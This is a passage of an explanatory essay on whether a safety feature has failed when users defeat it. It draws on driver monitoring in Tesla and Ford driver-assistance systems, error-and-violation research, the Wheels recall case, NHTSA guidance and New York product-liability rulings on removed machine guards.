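# When Users Defeat a Safety Feature: Standards for Deciding Whether the Feature Failed

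## What it means for a safety feature to fail when a user defeats it

A safety feature is a part of a product or service meant to prevent harm, such as a guard over a blade, a lock on a medicine cabinet, a camera that checks whether a driver is watching the road, or an AI model's refusal of a dangerous request. Some users defeat these features, meaning they deliberately stop them from working but keep using the product. In 2026, for example, drivers in China stuck small doll's heads in front of their Teslas' cabin cameras, and the cars registered the dolls as attentive drivers, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Owners Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Full Self-Driving*.

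Asking whether the camera failed can mean asking whether it did what its specification required, whether meeting the specification was enough to prevent the harm, or who is responsible for the harm. Tesla's system judges attention from the position of the head and eyes, and a doll has both. If the specification required nothing more, the camera met it. That doesn't settle whether a specification that a doll can satisfy is adequate, or whether the driver, the seller of the doll or Tesla should pay for a crash.

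An experiment by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology separates performance from specification more clearly, because drivers didn't need a gadget to defeat the feature. The researchers lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month to each of 14 people who had never used such a system. At that time Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, checked for attention with a sensor that measured turning force in the steering wheel. If a driver ignored its reminders, the alarms got louder, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of the feature for the rest of the trip. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the rate at which reminders escalated fell by 64% between the first week and the fourth, as drivers learned the timing. They did not become more attentive.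 Initial reminders became 26% more frequent, and around each alert the drivers looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. The sensor worked, but the specification was flawed because it accepted a nudge of the wheel as proof of attention. The percentages are rough, since the sample was small and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, but whatever the exact figures, a driver can nudge the wheel without paying attention.

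### Level 2 and the attentive driver

Attention matters so much here because of how the industry divides driving between the car and the human. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (the car drives everywhere). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed at the same time, usually by combining lane centering with adaptive cruise control, but the human is still the driver. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, includes the SAE chart, which reads, "You must constantly supervise these support features." Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are both Level 2, despite their names.

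A car's automation level records the role the manufacturer intends for the human, not how well the car drives. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving-car safety for about 30 years, points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a car could cross a continent without any help from its driver and still be Level 2, as long as the manufacturer's design assumes a human supervisor. He also stresses that a Level 2 system need not warn of a problem, so the human has to notice it unprompted.

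Engineers have known since about 1950 that even trained operators lose concentration on dull monitoring tasks, and better automation makes the problem worse. Koopman gives the example of a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row. Hardly any driver will be ready to brake at the thousandth. An uneventful drive can turn into a fatal crash within seconds, but a driver who has stopped paying attention may need tens of seconds to understand the situation again.

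Makers therefore add driver monitoring, the sensors and warnings that check whether the driver is attentive. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates crashes, says in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* that effective monitoring is essential. The car depends on an attentive driver for protection, and the monitor exists to ensure it has one, so a user who fools the monitor defeats more than a spare layer of protection.

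After a crash that investigators attribute to inattention, Koopman would ask whether the monitor detected the lapse and whether the car then did anything to reduce the risk, such as slowing down and finding a safe place to stop. A monitor can detect the lapse and still be part of a badly designed system if the only response is a beep.

### From slip to sabotage

User conduct can be ranked by how far the person intends to depart from safe use. The lowest rank is the slip, an action that does not go as the person planned. James Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008) gives the example of a physician who, without trying to get around any safeguard, writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5.

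A driver monitor can fail badly even when the driver is only inattentive and isn't trying to defeat it. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 mode, hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio at 74 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford driver had been looking at the infotainment display just before the impact, according to Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation*. CNN (2026) reported that the NTSB found the monitoring had failed to detect glances away from the road.

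An override is a deliberate action that the designer provided for, such as pressing the accelerator while cruise control is on. SAE's definition of Level 2, as quoted in *Unsafe At Any Level* in Communications of the ACM, requires that the system "disengages immediately upon driver request". A driver who overrides the system may be making a poor decision, but is using the product as designed.

Circumvention is deliberate and unauthorized. A driver might hang a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand, or hold a phone above the wheel so that the gaze tracker registers reading messages as watching traffic. Koopman adds sunglasses, which block gaze tracking, but the camera gets the same picture whether a driver wears them against a low sun or to take a nap. The IIHS volunteers are also hard to classify, because they made the movement the system required, but some of them did so to keep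 doing something else. A monitor cannot distinguish between these people using the signal alone, so its maker has to design for all of them.

Some users go further and alter the product itself. Electrek's *Tesla's self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads* (2026) reports that Tesla recently cracked down on more than 100,000 cars with hacked devices that enabled Full Self-Driving in countries that had not approved the software. The difference between circumventing a safeguard and altering the product ought to matter, because alteration usually takes more effort. Polet, Vanderhaegen and Wieringa's *Theory of Safety-Related Violations of System Barriers* (2002) builds on that difference. It separates barriers that workers can cross only by modifying the machine, such as grids and interlocks (devices that keep a machine from running until a safety condition is met), from barriers they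 can ignore without modifying it, such as labels and rules. In the field, workers cross labels and rules more often, because doing so takes almost no effort. Sensors such as the cabin camera belong in the first group, but the doll's head defeats the camera without altering the car, so in practice the camera is closer to a warning label than to an interlock.

Sabotage is the extreme case, in which the person wants to cause damage, as a vandal on a railway line does. Hardly anyone who defeats a safety feature on their own car or machine wants that.

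### Errors, violations and the designer's share

Safety researchers still divide this scale as Reason, a British psychologist, did, into errors and violations. Slips and mistakes are errors because the person did not intend to go wrong. A violation is a deliberate departure from a safety rule or practice. Reason's *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (2008) describes most violations as free of malice, meaning that the person intends to break the rule but not to cause harm.

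Fault for a violation depends partly on why the person broke the rule. Routine violations save effort, as when walkers cut across a park because the path is longer. Optimising violations serve a private goal, such as the pleasure of speed. Situational violations occur when the job is impossible within the rules. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together, but some couplings were too short to connect except at the moment of contact, when the buffers were compressed. The men stood between the wagons, and some died every year. Reason's remaining type, the exceptional violation, occurs in unusual circumstances, as at Chernobyl, where operators shut down one safety system after another to finish a test. A driver with a doll's head looks like a routine or optimising violator, since driving home doesn't require watching a film. A machinist who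 cannot clear a jam with the guard closed is in the same position as the shunters, and the design is much more at fault.

The violation itself seldom causes the injury. Reason observes that it raises the chance that a later error will be fatal. Driving at 100 mph may cause no harm until the driver misjudges a distance. Similarly, the driver behind the doll comes to no harm until the car makes a mistake that an attentive person would have caught, and each uneventful trip before then makes the driver more likely to repeat the violation.

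In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) distinguished active failures, which are errors and violations by the people at the controls, from latent failures, which are decisions by designers and managers that cause no harm until something triggers them. An industry analysis of nuclear plant events in 1983 and 1984 had identified 387 root causes, and Reason estimated that operators initiated only about 8% of them. That figure won't apply to cars, because drivers are amateurs with far fewer defences around them. The distinction is still useful, since a driver's trick and a decision an engineer made five years earlier can both be causes of the same crash.

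Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, gave the designer's share a name, and it is a confusing one. They divide the subject into four:

- *use*, the voluntary switching on or off of automation;
- *misuse*, relying on it too much, so that monitoring fails;
- *disuse*, neglecting it, commonly because of false alarms;
- *abuse*, automating a task without due regard for what this does to human performance.

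Designers and managers commit abuse in this sense, and it can lead to misuse and disuse by everyone else. In American vehicle recall law, abuse instead means what owners do to their cars. The law distinguishes ordinary abuse, which a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, from gross abuse, which it cannot.

The doll's head fits more than one of these categories because its owner relies too much on the automated driving and also defeats the attention warnings. False alarms may be part of the reason owners defeat the warnings. In the IIHS experiment, the 14 drivers set off 3,858 attention warnings, about half of them while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

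### Two starting positions

One view is that a successful defeat proves nothing about the product, because the same determined user would have defeated every product. InsideEVs remarks that if a carmaker closes one gap, such drivers will look for another, and that a monitor strict enough to stop them all would annoy everyone else into giving up the feature. In its safety encyclopaedia, the ILO, the United Nations labour agency, reports similar experience from workplaces, where designers cannot anticipate everything that people will do and workers often treat a "foolproof" machine as a challenge. Tesla made a related argument after Walter Huang died in a Model X in California in 2018, saying that the crash could have happened only because Huang was not watching the road, despite the car's warnings.

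Others argue that a safety feature has to work despite human lapses and shortcuts, so one that gives way to them at once has failed at its purpose. Carmakers fit cameras to monitor drivers, for example, because drivers don't reliably watch the road. Electrek wrote, "If a $30 toy can bypass your safety system, your safety system needs work." *Unsafe At Any Level* responds to Tesla's statement about Huang by arguing that the designers could have foreseen the crash, since decades of studies had predicted that people would fail at this kind of supervision.

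Some evidence suggests that blaming users achieves little. Reason reports a test on 182 operators of a North Sea platform, in which four factors explained 64% of the variation in rule-breaking: whether the operators expected to break rules, whether they had the opportunity to work another way, how highly they rated their own skill, and how well the work was planned. A rival model, in which people break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them, explained 20%, and adding it to the four factors raised the total only to 67%. Motorway drivers differ from offshore crews, but they have even less supervision.

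Both positions are partly right but claim too much. Some user will always defeat a safety feature, but a defeat that takes a workshop and a week is different evidence from one that takes a suction cup. Even an easy defeat doesn't prove that the maker failed if the only tougher design would have driven careful users to switch the feature off. Koopman accepts that no maker can prevent every sophisticated trick, but still expects every maker to make reasonable efforts against the foreseeable ones.

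Deciding what "reasonable" and "foreseeable" require involves six separate judgements. Foreseeability is whether the maker could have predicted the conduct from ordinary human behaviour. The design duty is what the maker then had to do about it without making the product too expensive. Motive matters because a design that makes honest work slow or impossible gives users a reason to defeat it. Resistance is the time, skill and equipment needed to defeat the feature, which a laboratory can measure. Responsibility is how blame is divided between maker and user once someone is hurt. Results are the harm prevented or caused across all users, most of whom may never try to defeat anything. These judgements can conflict. A driver monitor that a toy can fool may still keep most drivers' eyes on the road, while one that nobody can fool may irritate so many drivers that it protects very few.

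## How US vehicle law separates ordinary from gross abuse

The distinction between ordinary and gross abuse in American vehicle recall law comes from a dispute over pickup truck wheels. Tesla later recalled Autopilot under the same law. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required manufacturers to notify owners of any safety-related defect, but Congress left the word "defect" almost undefined. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as the *Wheels* case, was the first appeals court decision on what the word meant. General Motors (GM) blamed its broken wheels on owners who overloaded their trucks, and the judges had to decide whether overloading excused the company.

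A defect finding under this Act requires the manufacturer to warn owners and, since Congress amended the Act in 1974, to repair the vehicle for free. It does not decide who pays for an injury, which is a matter for tort law. The court held that tort law's rules of fault did not control the meaning of "defect" in the Act.

### Wheels that broke under load

For the 1960 to 1965 model years, GM fitted about 200,000 of its three-quarter-ton pickups with an optional three-piece Kelsey-Hayes wheel. Buyers liked it because they could change the tyre in the field. Camper owners also liked its small diameter, which let the camper body sit closer to the ground.

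Some of the wheels broke suddenly. In September 1968 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader reported an accident that injured someone, and the federal bureau that later became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation. GM knew of 53 failures and blamed the loads. The bureau's investigators suspected a manufacturing fault and calculated that 96% of the known failures happened at loads below the wheel's design strength. In November 1970 the bureau ordered GM to notify owners. GM refused, and the government sued.

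Much of the argument was about what the load limit was. A truck's gross weight rating covers the truck and everything on it. With these wheels the rating was between 5,500 and 6,700 lb, depending on the tyres, but the plate that GM fixed to every truck gave a maximum of 7,500 lb. An owner who trusted the plate could unknowingly exceed the rating by as much as 36%. The plate referred owners to a chart in the manual, but GM had left these wheels out of it. A table on tyre inflation elsewhere in the manual listed the capacity of each tyre, but an owner who multiplied that by four would get 7,200 lb for a truck whose correct rating was 6,000 lb.

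The government relied on sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 wheel failures in total. Its statistician projected that investigators could have collected 707 statements covering 1,503 failures by contacting every owner known to have reported one. GM did not deny that a significant number of wheels had failed, but argued that the statements did not demonstrate "even one failure" on an ordinary pickup carrying a permitted load.

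### The two tests the court rejected

The government argued that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever had caused them. GM wanted to count only failures on trucks that owners had kept within its specifications. The trial judge sided with the government in 1974, and held that GM's only defence was that the failures hadn't happened.

Judge Leventhal, writing for the appeals court, rejected both. Congress had meant the Act to protect more than careful drivers who follow the manual. In the Senate hearings, one supporter had spoken of protecting the owner who is "lackadaisical" and neglects maintenance and tyre pressure. GM's own lawyer had told the bureau in 1969, "We know, we always have known, everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion." In a letter the same year, GM predicted that owners would go on exceeding the limits. A manufacturer that expects overloading has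 to build in a margin for it, and at the appeal hearing GM's counsel conceded that this "may very well be true".

The government's test went too far the other way. The Act protects the public from "unreasonable" risk. Its drafters chose that word so that regulators would use common sense in weighing safety against cost. Tyres wear out and bulbs burn out without being defective. Leventhal gave the example of a wheel that collapses under four times its specified load, which he took to be twice the heaviest load realistically expected. Under the trial judge's test, enough of those collapses would have proved a defect. He also cited a 1974 House report, which said that manufacturers need not correct a condition if they can show that it resulted from abuse or poor maintenance.

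The court's rule lies between the two. A vehicle or part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, which includes reasonably foreseeable owner abuse, called "ordinary abuse" by the court. Failures from unforeseeable, or "gross", abuse do not count, nor do those from normal ageing and wear.

The most difficult term is "foreseeable", which the court defined in a footnote as the expected range of actual operation, judged by past experience with comparable vehicles and by what the manufacturer told owners about the vehicle's capabilities. Its example of unforeseeable use was loading a truck of this model to 12,000 lb. The court accepted that a handful of the more than 300,000 owners might do this, and even that it was "perhaps probable". Abuse can therefore be gross even when the manufacturer can be fairly sure that some owner will commit it.

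### Who has to prove what

The trial judge had worried that if causes mattered, the government would have to show that no owner had ever abused a truck that failed, which hardly anyone could prove years later. The D.C. Circuit solved this with a presumption. The government first shows a significant number of failures, meaning more than a trivial number but usually far less than a large percentage. What counts as significant depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and the part's importance to the vehicle's safety.

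The government also has to rule out age and wear. For a part that should last as long as the vehicle, such as a wheel, the number of failures is enough by itself. For a part that owners replace periodically, the government must show that the failures came before the usual replacement age.

The court then presumes that the failures happened either within the specifications or under ordinary abuse. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption by proving gross abuse, but raising the possibility is not enough. Proving it for some failures won't help if a significant number remain. A manufacturer can also try to limit the finding to a distinct type of use. For instance, if a part failed only in police cars, owners of family cars with the same part might not need a notice.

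Neither side won on the wheels themselves. The court reversed the judgment and sent the case back because the government's own evidence raised the question of gross abuse. One owner had run his truck at a total weight of 9,700 lb and another at about 8,000 lb, but others reported failures at 5,600 lb or on a truck that mostly carried passengers. Most of the owners' statements gave no loading history because the government's lawyers had thought it irrelevant and hadn't asked for it. The bureau's interviews with owners had turned up 52 failures at loads below the wheel's full capacity of 2,060 lb, but the lawyers had apparently never obtained sworn statements about them.

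Leventhal suggested that the government might well win at trial. Given the 7,500 lb plate, even substantial overloading could count as ordinary abuse. More than 40 of the 160 owners believed the figure on the plate, and some said dealers had confirmed it. A 1965 Chevrolet brochure showed one of these pickups carrying a large camper and towing a motorboat. GM replied that campers had become much bigger and more popular in the mid-1960s than it could have anticipated. GM had designed the wheel for a 15% overload, which an expert for the consumer side considered too little.

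### Why GM's warning letters did not help

GM also argued that its letters to owners had dealt with the overloaded trucks, so the government now had to prove a defect in the rest. In May 1969 it had begun writing to 280,000 truck owners about the dangers of overloading and overinflation. In October it wrote again and offered free replacement wheels for trucks with campers or other special bodies. GM estimated that there were 50,000 such trucks.

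The court disagreed, partly because the bureau had reserved the right to take further action when it accepted the October offer. The larger problem was that GM had not clearly described the defect, as the Act required. The government argued that the defect was a wheel with too little margin for the loads it would foreseeably carry. GM described dangerous uses instead and admitted no defect. The May letter advised owners to act if they had carried excessive loads for a "substantial period of time", which implied that a short overload was harmless. The October offer may have led the owners of plain trucks to think their wheels were fine.

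The difference can affect how many owners respond to a recall. According to a Senate report that the court cited, 75% of owners responded when the manufacturer paid for the repair, compared with 7.6% in one case where GM refused to pay.

Warnings do matter earlier, when a court works out what use the manufacturer should have expected. The 7,500 lb load plate hurt GM, though a clear and correct one would have helped it. Similarly, a carmaker that plainly tells drivers to keep watching the road can argue that inattention falls outside the expected range. But if drivers have ignored that instruction for years, the carmaker should expect them to keep ignoring it.

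### The 2016 bulletin on automated driving

In Enforcement Guidance Bulletin 2016-02, NHTSA (2016) applied the *Wheels* rule to automated driving, including driver assistance. Some commenters on a draft wanted manufacturers to ensure that "predictable abuse" of the new systems did not create unreasonable risks. Citing *Wheels*, NHTSA agreed that such risks may be safety-related defects. It also told manufacturers to account for "any foreseeable misuse", particularly where the driver must interact with the system while driving.

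NHTSA gave two examples of designs that may pose an unreasonable risk even if no part breaks. In the first, an electronic gearshift gives the driver no physical cue about which gear is engaged, so the driver may get out thinking the car is in park when it isn't. The car neither warns the driver effectively nor immobilises itself when the door opens. The second is a system that lets the driver hand over control but doesn't adequately allow for a distracted driver who must suddenly take it back. Both examples involve confused or distracted drivers, and NHTSA gave no example of a driver who deliberately fools the car.

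The bulletin also goes beyond *Wheels* on evidence. NHTSA considers a record of failures necessary only when it doesn't know the engineering cause. If it knows why software is hazardous, it considers the software defective even if it has never failed on the road. NHTSA must still show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk, which depends on the harm the defect is likely to cause in future. For a severe hazard, a very small number of expected injuries can be enough.

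All this is guidance without the force of law, as NHTSA acknowledged at the time. It still appears to be in effect in 2026. Under the Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), a rule in force since 27 May, the department's agencies must post all their effective guidance online and may not rely on anything they have rescinded. The *DOT Guidance Portal* applies the same restriction to guidance missing from the official collections. NHTSA's *Guidance Documents* list still included the 2016 bulletin in November 2025, and the department's website still carried a page for it in June 2026 with no notice of withdrawal. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a July summary of the agency's changes in this field since April 2025, does not mention a withdrawal either. If NHTSA did withdraw the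 bulletin, the *Wheels* decision would remain, because it interprets the Act itself.

### A weight on the steering wheel

Suppose a driver hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool a turning-force sensor, then ignores the road. This is plainly reckless. Suppose also that the practice is well known, and the carmaker has seen videos of it and the weights on sale. Is it gross abuse or ordinary abuse?

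One can argue for ordinary abuse from the court's definitions, because they depend on what the manufacturer could expect, not on how badly the owner behaved. The court treats "gross" as another word for unforeseeable in one passage, and in another allows the defence only for abuse that is "gross and unforeseeable". On either wording, the carmaker has no defence if the whole industry expects the practice, however reckless the driver. An email in which the carmaker's engineers discuss steering-wheel weights would weaken its case as much as the GM lawyer's remark about overloading weakened GM's. An advertising film of a driver with both hands in their lap could also weaken it, since such a film resembles GM's brochure with the camper.

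The carmaker would point to the 12,000 lb truck. The court thought a few owners might well load a truck that heavily but still called it unforeseeable, so knowing that a practice exists doesn't make it foreseeable. If one driver in 10,000 used a weight, the same rate among the 300,000 trucks would be about 30, which is not far from a handful. The carmaker could add that an overloaded truck is doing its normal job with too much on board, often because the owner misread the limit, while a driver who hangs up a weight knows the limit and is disabling the device that enforces it. The senators the court quoted had careless owners in mind, and the opinion doesn't address owners who deliberately defeat a safety feature.

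The argument for ordinary abuse fits the opinion better, as long as the practice is common. Under the court's definition, recklessness matters only to the extent that it makes the conduct rarer. About a quarter of the trucks with these wheels carried campers or other special bodies, and the court was willing to believe that GM should have foreseen large campers, but not abuse involving a handful of trucks in 300,000. The share of drivers who use weights is presumably between the two, and the opinion doesn't say what share within that range would make the abuse ordinary.

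The court also left open when a manufacturer must have foreseen the abuse. GM's officials said they could not have predicted such heavy loads when they first offered the wheels, and the judges left that question for trial. The date matters even more for a carmaker that can change its software after sale. NHTSA's bulletin describes a continuing obligation to address risks that emerge once vehicles are on the road, which would make it hard for the carmaker to keep claiming it did not know about them.

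NHTSA might not have to win the argument over whether using weights is gross abuse. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that it finds 200 crashes in which a driver assistance system kept going while the driver was inattentive, and the carmaker proves that 40 of the drivers had used weights. Even if those 40 are gross abuse, the carmaker still has to explain the other 160 crashes. Some of those drivers will only have nudged the wheel to quiet the alarms, as volunteers in the IIHS experiment learned to do within a month, and it is very hard to call that unforeseeable.

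### When nothing has broken

That reasoning assumes something has failed. The truck wheels broke, so the two sides could count the failures and argue about the causes. But a sensor that registers the pull of a weight is measuring correctly, so a carmaker could say its monitor has never failed.

It could cite *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), a US District Court for the District of Columbia case about GM's 1980 X-cars, about a million front-wheel-drive cars. The government sought a recall, alleging that the rear wheels tended to lock too early under braking. Judge Jackson found for GM on the defect claims. He pointed out that wheels can lock while the brakes are "performing precisely as intended", because the driver has braked too hard for the road, and that a skid is not in itself a sign of a defect. He also wrote that the presumption arises from "defect-induced failures". That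 seems to demand more than *Wheels* did, since the presumption was meant to spare the government from proving the cause.

The remark about skids does not rule out finding a defect in brakes that lock more readily than they should. From the appeal in the same case, NHTSA took the principle that a defect finding may depend on how a vehicle's failure rate compares with its peers'. On that approach, a monitor would not be defective just because a weight can fool it, but it might be if competitors' monitors were much harder to fool. *Wheels* also supports the government, because Leventhal held that a defect finding doesn't require an engineering or manufacturing fault. He described the possible defect in the wheels as an inadequate margin of safety, and a monitor that registers any steady pull as a hand arguably has no margin either.

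It is also unclear what NHTSA would count. If the monitor fails every time it accepts a weight as a hand, there could be many failures, but everyone would know their cause. The presumption would then add little, because it exists to fill gaps in the evidence about how owners used their vehicles. Crashes would be better to count, and there are more data on them than the bureau had in 1970. NHTSA received reports of 787 alleged crashes involving Level 2 systems between June and the end of 2025. But a report that the system was on doesn't show that the driver was inattentive, let alone that a better monitor would have prevented the crash.

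NHTSA could try to avoid counting by relying on its view that a known cause is enough, since engineers know exactly why the sensor accepts a weight. It cites as one precedent a 1977 case about GM carburettors that could cause engine fires, but the court there called the carburettor "admittedly defective". The decision shows how few injuries can justify a recall once there is a defect, and no carmaker would concede that its monitor is defective.

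The department's 2026 rule may also make NHTSA more cautious, because it bars the agency from relying on "unduly expansive interpretations" of a statute in enforcement. If NHTSA went ahead and the carmaker refused to recall the vehicles, a court would decide the question afresh, and the government would have to prove the defect.

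## What reasonable foreseeability requires of a designer

The *Wheels* rule counts failures under foreseeable abuse towards a defect, but in a tort case over an injury, the injured person must show both that the maker could foresee the misuse and that it should have designed the product differently because of that misuse, or at least warned about it. According to *When Must Manufacturers Anticipate Product Misuse?*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the misuse must have "rendered the product defective", and the maker must have known of it, or had reason to, at the time of sale.

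The New York Court of Appeals discussed two household tools in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co.* (1980), a leading case on defeated machine guards. People foreseeably use screwdrivers to pry the lids off cans, and the court expected the maker to make the shank strong enough for that. It is just as foreseeable that people will cut themselves with kitchen knives, but the court accepted that danger because a knife that can't cut is useless.

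Foreseeability is still necessary. *Product Liability and Safety* (Keenan, Graham and Berglund, 2026) lists unforeseeable misuse as a complete defence in American law if it caused the injury. It also lists a separate defence for material alteration of the product, which it describes without a foreseeability condition. A case can therefore depend on whether the court regards the user's action as misuse or alteration.

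### Two tests for a defective design

American courts decide whether a design is defective by one of two tests, or a mixture of them. Under the older test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body whose restatements many courts follow. Under the newer test, courts weigh the product's risk against its utility. The Restatement (Third) of 1998 normally requires the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible design that would have reduced the harm at acceptable cost.

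Clune (2024) reports in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* that about half the states have dropped or restricted the older consumer expectations test in favour of the newer risk-utility test. Critics of the consumer expectations test call it vague and easy for juries to misuse, while its supporters think it best serves the people product liability law is supposed to help.

The choice between the consumer-expectations test and the risk-utility test matters when someone has defeated a safety feature. A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel expects it to defeat the sensor, so the car is no more dangerous than the driver expected. A pedestrian has no expectations about the sensor, so the consumer-expectations test fits pedestrians badly. Under the risk-utility test, a lawyer for either one would have to describe a better monitor, perhaps a cabin camera combined with the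 wheel sensor, and show its cost and whether it would have prevented the crash.

### Remove the hazard, guard against it, warn about it

A designer who foresees a misuse should first try to remove the hazard, then guard against whatever remains, and only then warn about the rest. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires makers to take these steps in that order. American law is similar but less formal. In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* summarises the Restatement (Third) as requiring the maker to design the product to eliminate or minimise a foreseeable risk, and to warn of the risks that remain.

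The New York Court of Appeals case *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014) illustrates all the steps. A post-hole digger, powered by a tractor through a rotating shaft, had injured a girl. Where the shaft met the gearbox, a nut and the head of a bolt stuck out and could catch clothing. An engineer for the girl said that a collar without protruding parts, similar to the one at the tractor end of the shaft, would have removed the hazard at little extra cost. The makers had instead covered the joint with a plastic shield and added decals warning people not to run the digger without it.

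Each step down the list depends more on the user. A smooth collar works whatever the farmer does, a shield works as long as it stays on, and a decal works only if someone reads it and obeys. A designer worried about circumvention has an extra reason to start at the top, since removing the hazard leaves no safety feature for the user to defeat.

### A hole in the safety gate

Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked for about three weeks at Plastic Jewel Parts, which made plastic beads. In October 1971 his hand went through a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the machine closed on it. Reed-Prentice had built the machine with a gate that covered the whole moulding area and an interlock that kept the machine from running while the gate was open. But Plastic Jewel wanted to mould its beads directly onto a continuous nylon cord, which couldn't pass through a closed gate, so the company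 cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's Plexiglas window. The interlock still worked, but anyone could now reach into the machine while it ran.

Reed-Prentice knew about the practice. Its representatives had visited the plant shortly before the sale and seen other machines with holes in their gates, and the plant manager had asked whether the company could design a gate that suited the work. In a letter, Reed-Prentice said it would make no changes and complained that the customer had "completely flaunted the safeties built into this machine." The jury assigned 40% of the liability to Reed-Prentice and the rest to the employer.

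The New York Court of Appeals threw out the verdict. It held that a manufacturer is not liable when someone substantially alters a safe product after the sale and the alteration causes the injury. Chief Judge Cooke wrote that this applies to the destruction of a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". The accident would have been impossible with the gate intact. The employer had destroyed the gate for its own production needs, and a manufacturer can't track what every later owner does to each product. Cooke thought a wider duty would amount to absolute liability for all product injuries. He acknowledged that workers' compensation law often prevents injured employees from suing their employers, but did not think this justified making the manufacturer pay instead.

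Judge Fuchsberg dissented. The machine cost $28,000, and an expert had described two ways to make it safe for stringing beads. For $200, Reed-Prentice could have fitted two widely spaced buttons that the operator had to hold down, one with each hand, to keep the machine running. For $400 to $500, it could have replaced the horizontal gate with a vertical one that let the beads out without a dangerously wide opening. Fuchsberg likened selling this customer the machine to handing a boy a loaded gun. He also thought the maker should have warned the workers.

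The majority's reasoning is persuasive for a maker that sells to thousands of strangers, but much less so for one that knows what a particular customer will do. This was Plastic Jewel's fourth such machine, and the company had cut the same hole in the other three. The gate also may not have been sound when Reed-Prentice sold it, since it prevented the machine from doing the one job this customer wanted it for. The expert's two modifications were the sort of reasonable alternative designs that the risk-utility test requires. The majority mentioned them but found no evidence of a defect, because the gate would have protected Robinson if Plastic Jewel had left it intact.

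Other New York judges have applied the rule to interlocks. In the New York Appellate Division's *Lovelace v Ametek Inc* (1985), someone had tampered with the devices that kept an extractor from starting with its covers open, and had welded the lock. The judges held that the maker would not be responsible even if it could have foreseen this during the 60 years between manufacture and accident. In a later case posted by the New York Courts, the maker of an envelope-making machine won after showing that its safety feature had been "difficult-to-remove". On that reasoning, a maker whose guard comes off in seconds would have a weaker defence.

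### The duty to warn about a missing guard

In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the court limited the protection it had given makers. Luis Liriano, another 17-year-old, had been working in a supermarket's meat department for a week in 1993 when he lost his hand and lower forearm in a meat grinder. According to Bowbeer and Killoran's *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1999), Hobart had sold the grinder in or before 1961 with a guard held on by three rivets. The guard stayed in place for more than 30 years, until the supermarket removed it a few weeks before the accident. In 1962 Hobart began labeling new grinders with a warning not to remove the guard, but this one was too old to have the label. Hobart also learned over the years that some buyers were forcing the guards off.

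The trial judge dismissed the claim that the design was defective, but let the jury decide whether Hobart should have warned users. A federal appeals court then asked New York's highest court whether a maker protected from design liability under *Robinson* can still be liable for failing to warn, and the court answered that it can. The New York Court of Appeals' *1998*, a review of that year's decisions, says that makers must warn against dangerous modifications they can reasonably foresee. In New York, therefore, foreseeability determines whether a maker must warn about the removal of a sound guard, but not whether it must design against removal.

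A label costs far less than a guard that nobody can remove, and it may reach people who had nothing to do with the removal. The federal court built on this reasoning in 1999, when it held that even if everyone can see that a grinder is dangerous, a jury could find that some workers don't know that guards exist or that the machine shouldn't be used without one. The judges compared the label to a road sign at the foot of a steep hill that directs drivers to a flatter route. Drivers can see the hill, but they may not know about the other route.

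Bowbeer, then a lawyer at 3M, and Killoran, a partner in a law firm, thought the decision defied common sense. Liriano could not read English. The grinder had originally carried another label telling users to push the meat in with a stick, but it was gone by the time of the accident. The federal court nevertheless let the jury infer that a warning would have prevented the injury, unless Hobart could show otherwise. Both facts are good reasons to doubt that a label would have saved Liriano's hand, but they are weaker objections to the duty to warn, since many other workers can read the label and a colleague can explain it to those who can't. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes a proposal by law professors James Henderson and Aaron Twerski to tighten the test. An injured person would have to propose a "reasonable alternative warning", just as they must propose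 an alternative design in a design case.

The jury assigned 5% of the liability to Hobart and 95% to the supermarket that employed Liriano. A partial retrial later assigned a third of the responsibility to Liriano himself.

A warning does little to stop people who defeat a feature on purpose. A driver who buys a steering-wheel weight, for example, already knows what the sensor is for. The duty to warn in *Liriano* could help someone who borrows the car without knowing that the monitor no longer works, but only if the car can display that fact.

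### When the guard was poor to begin with

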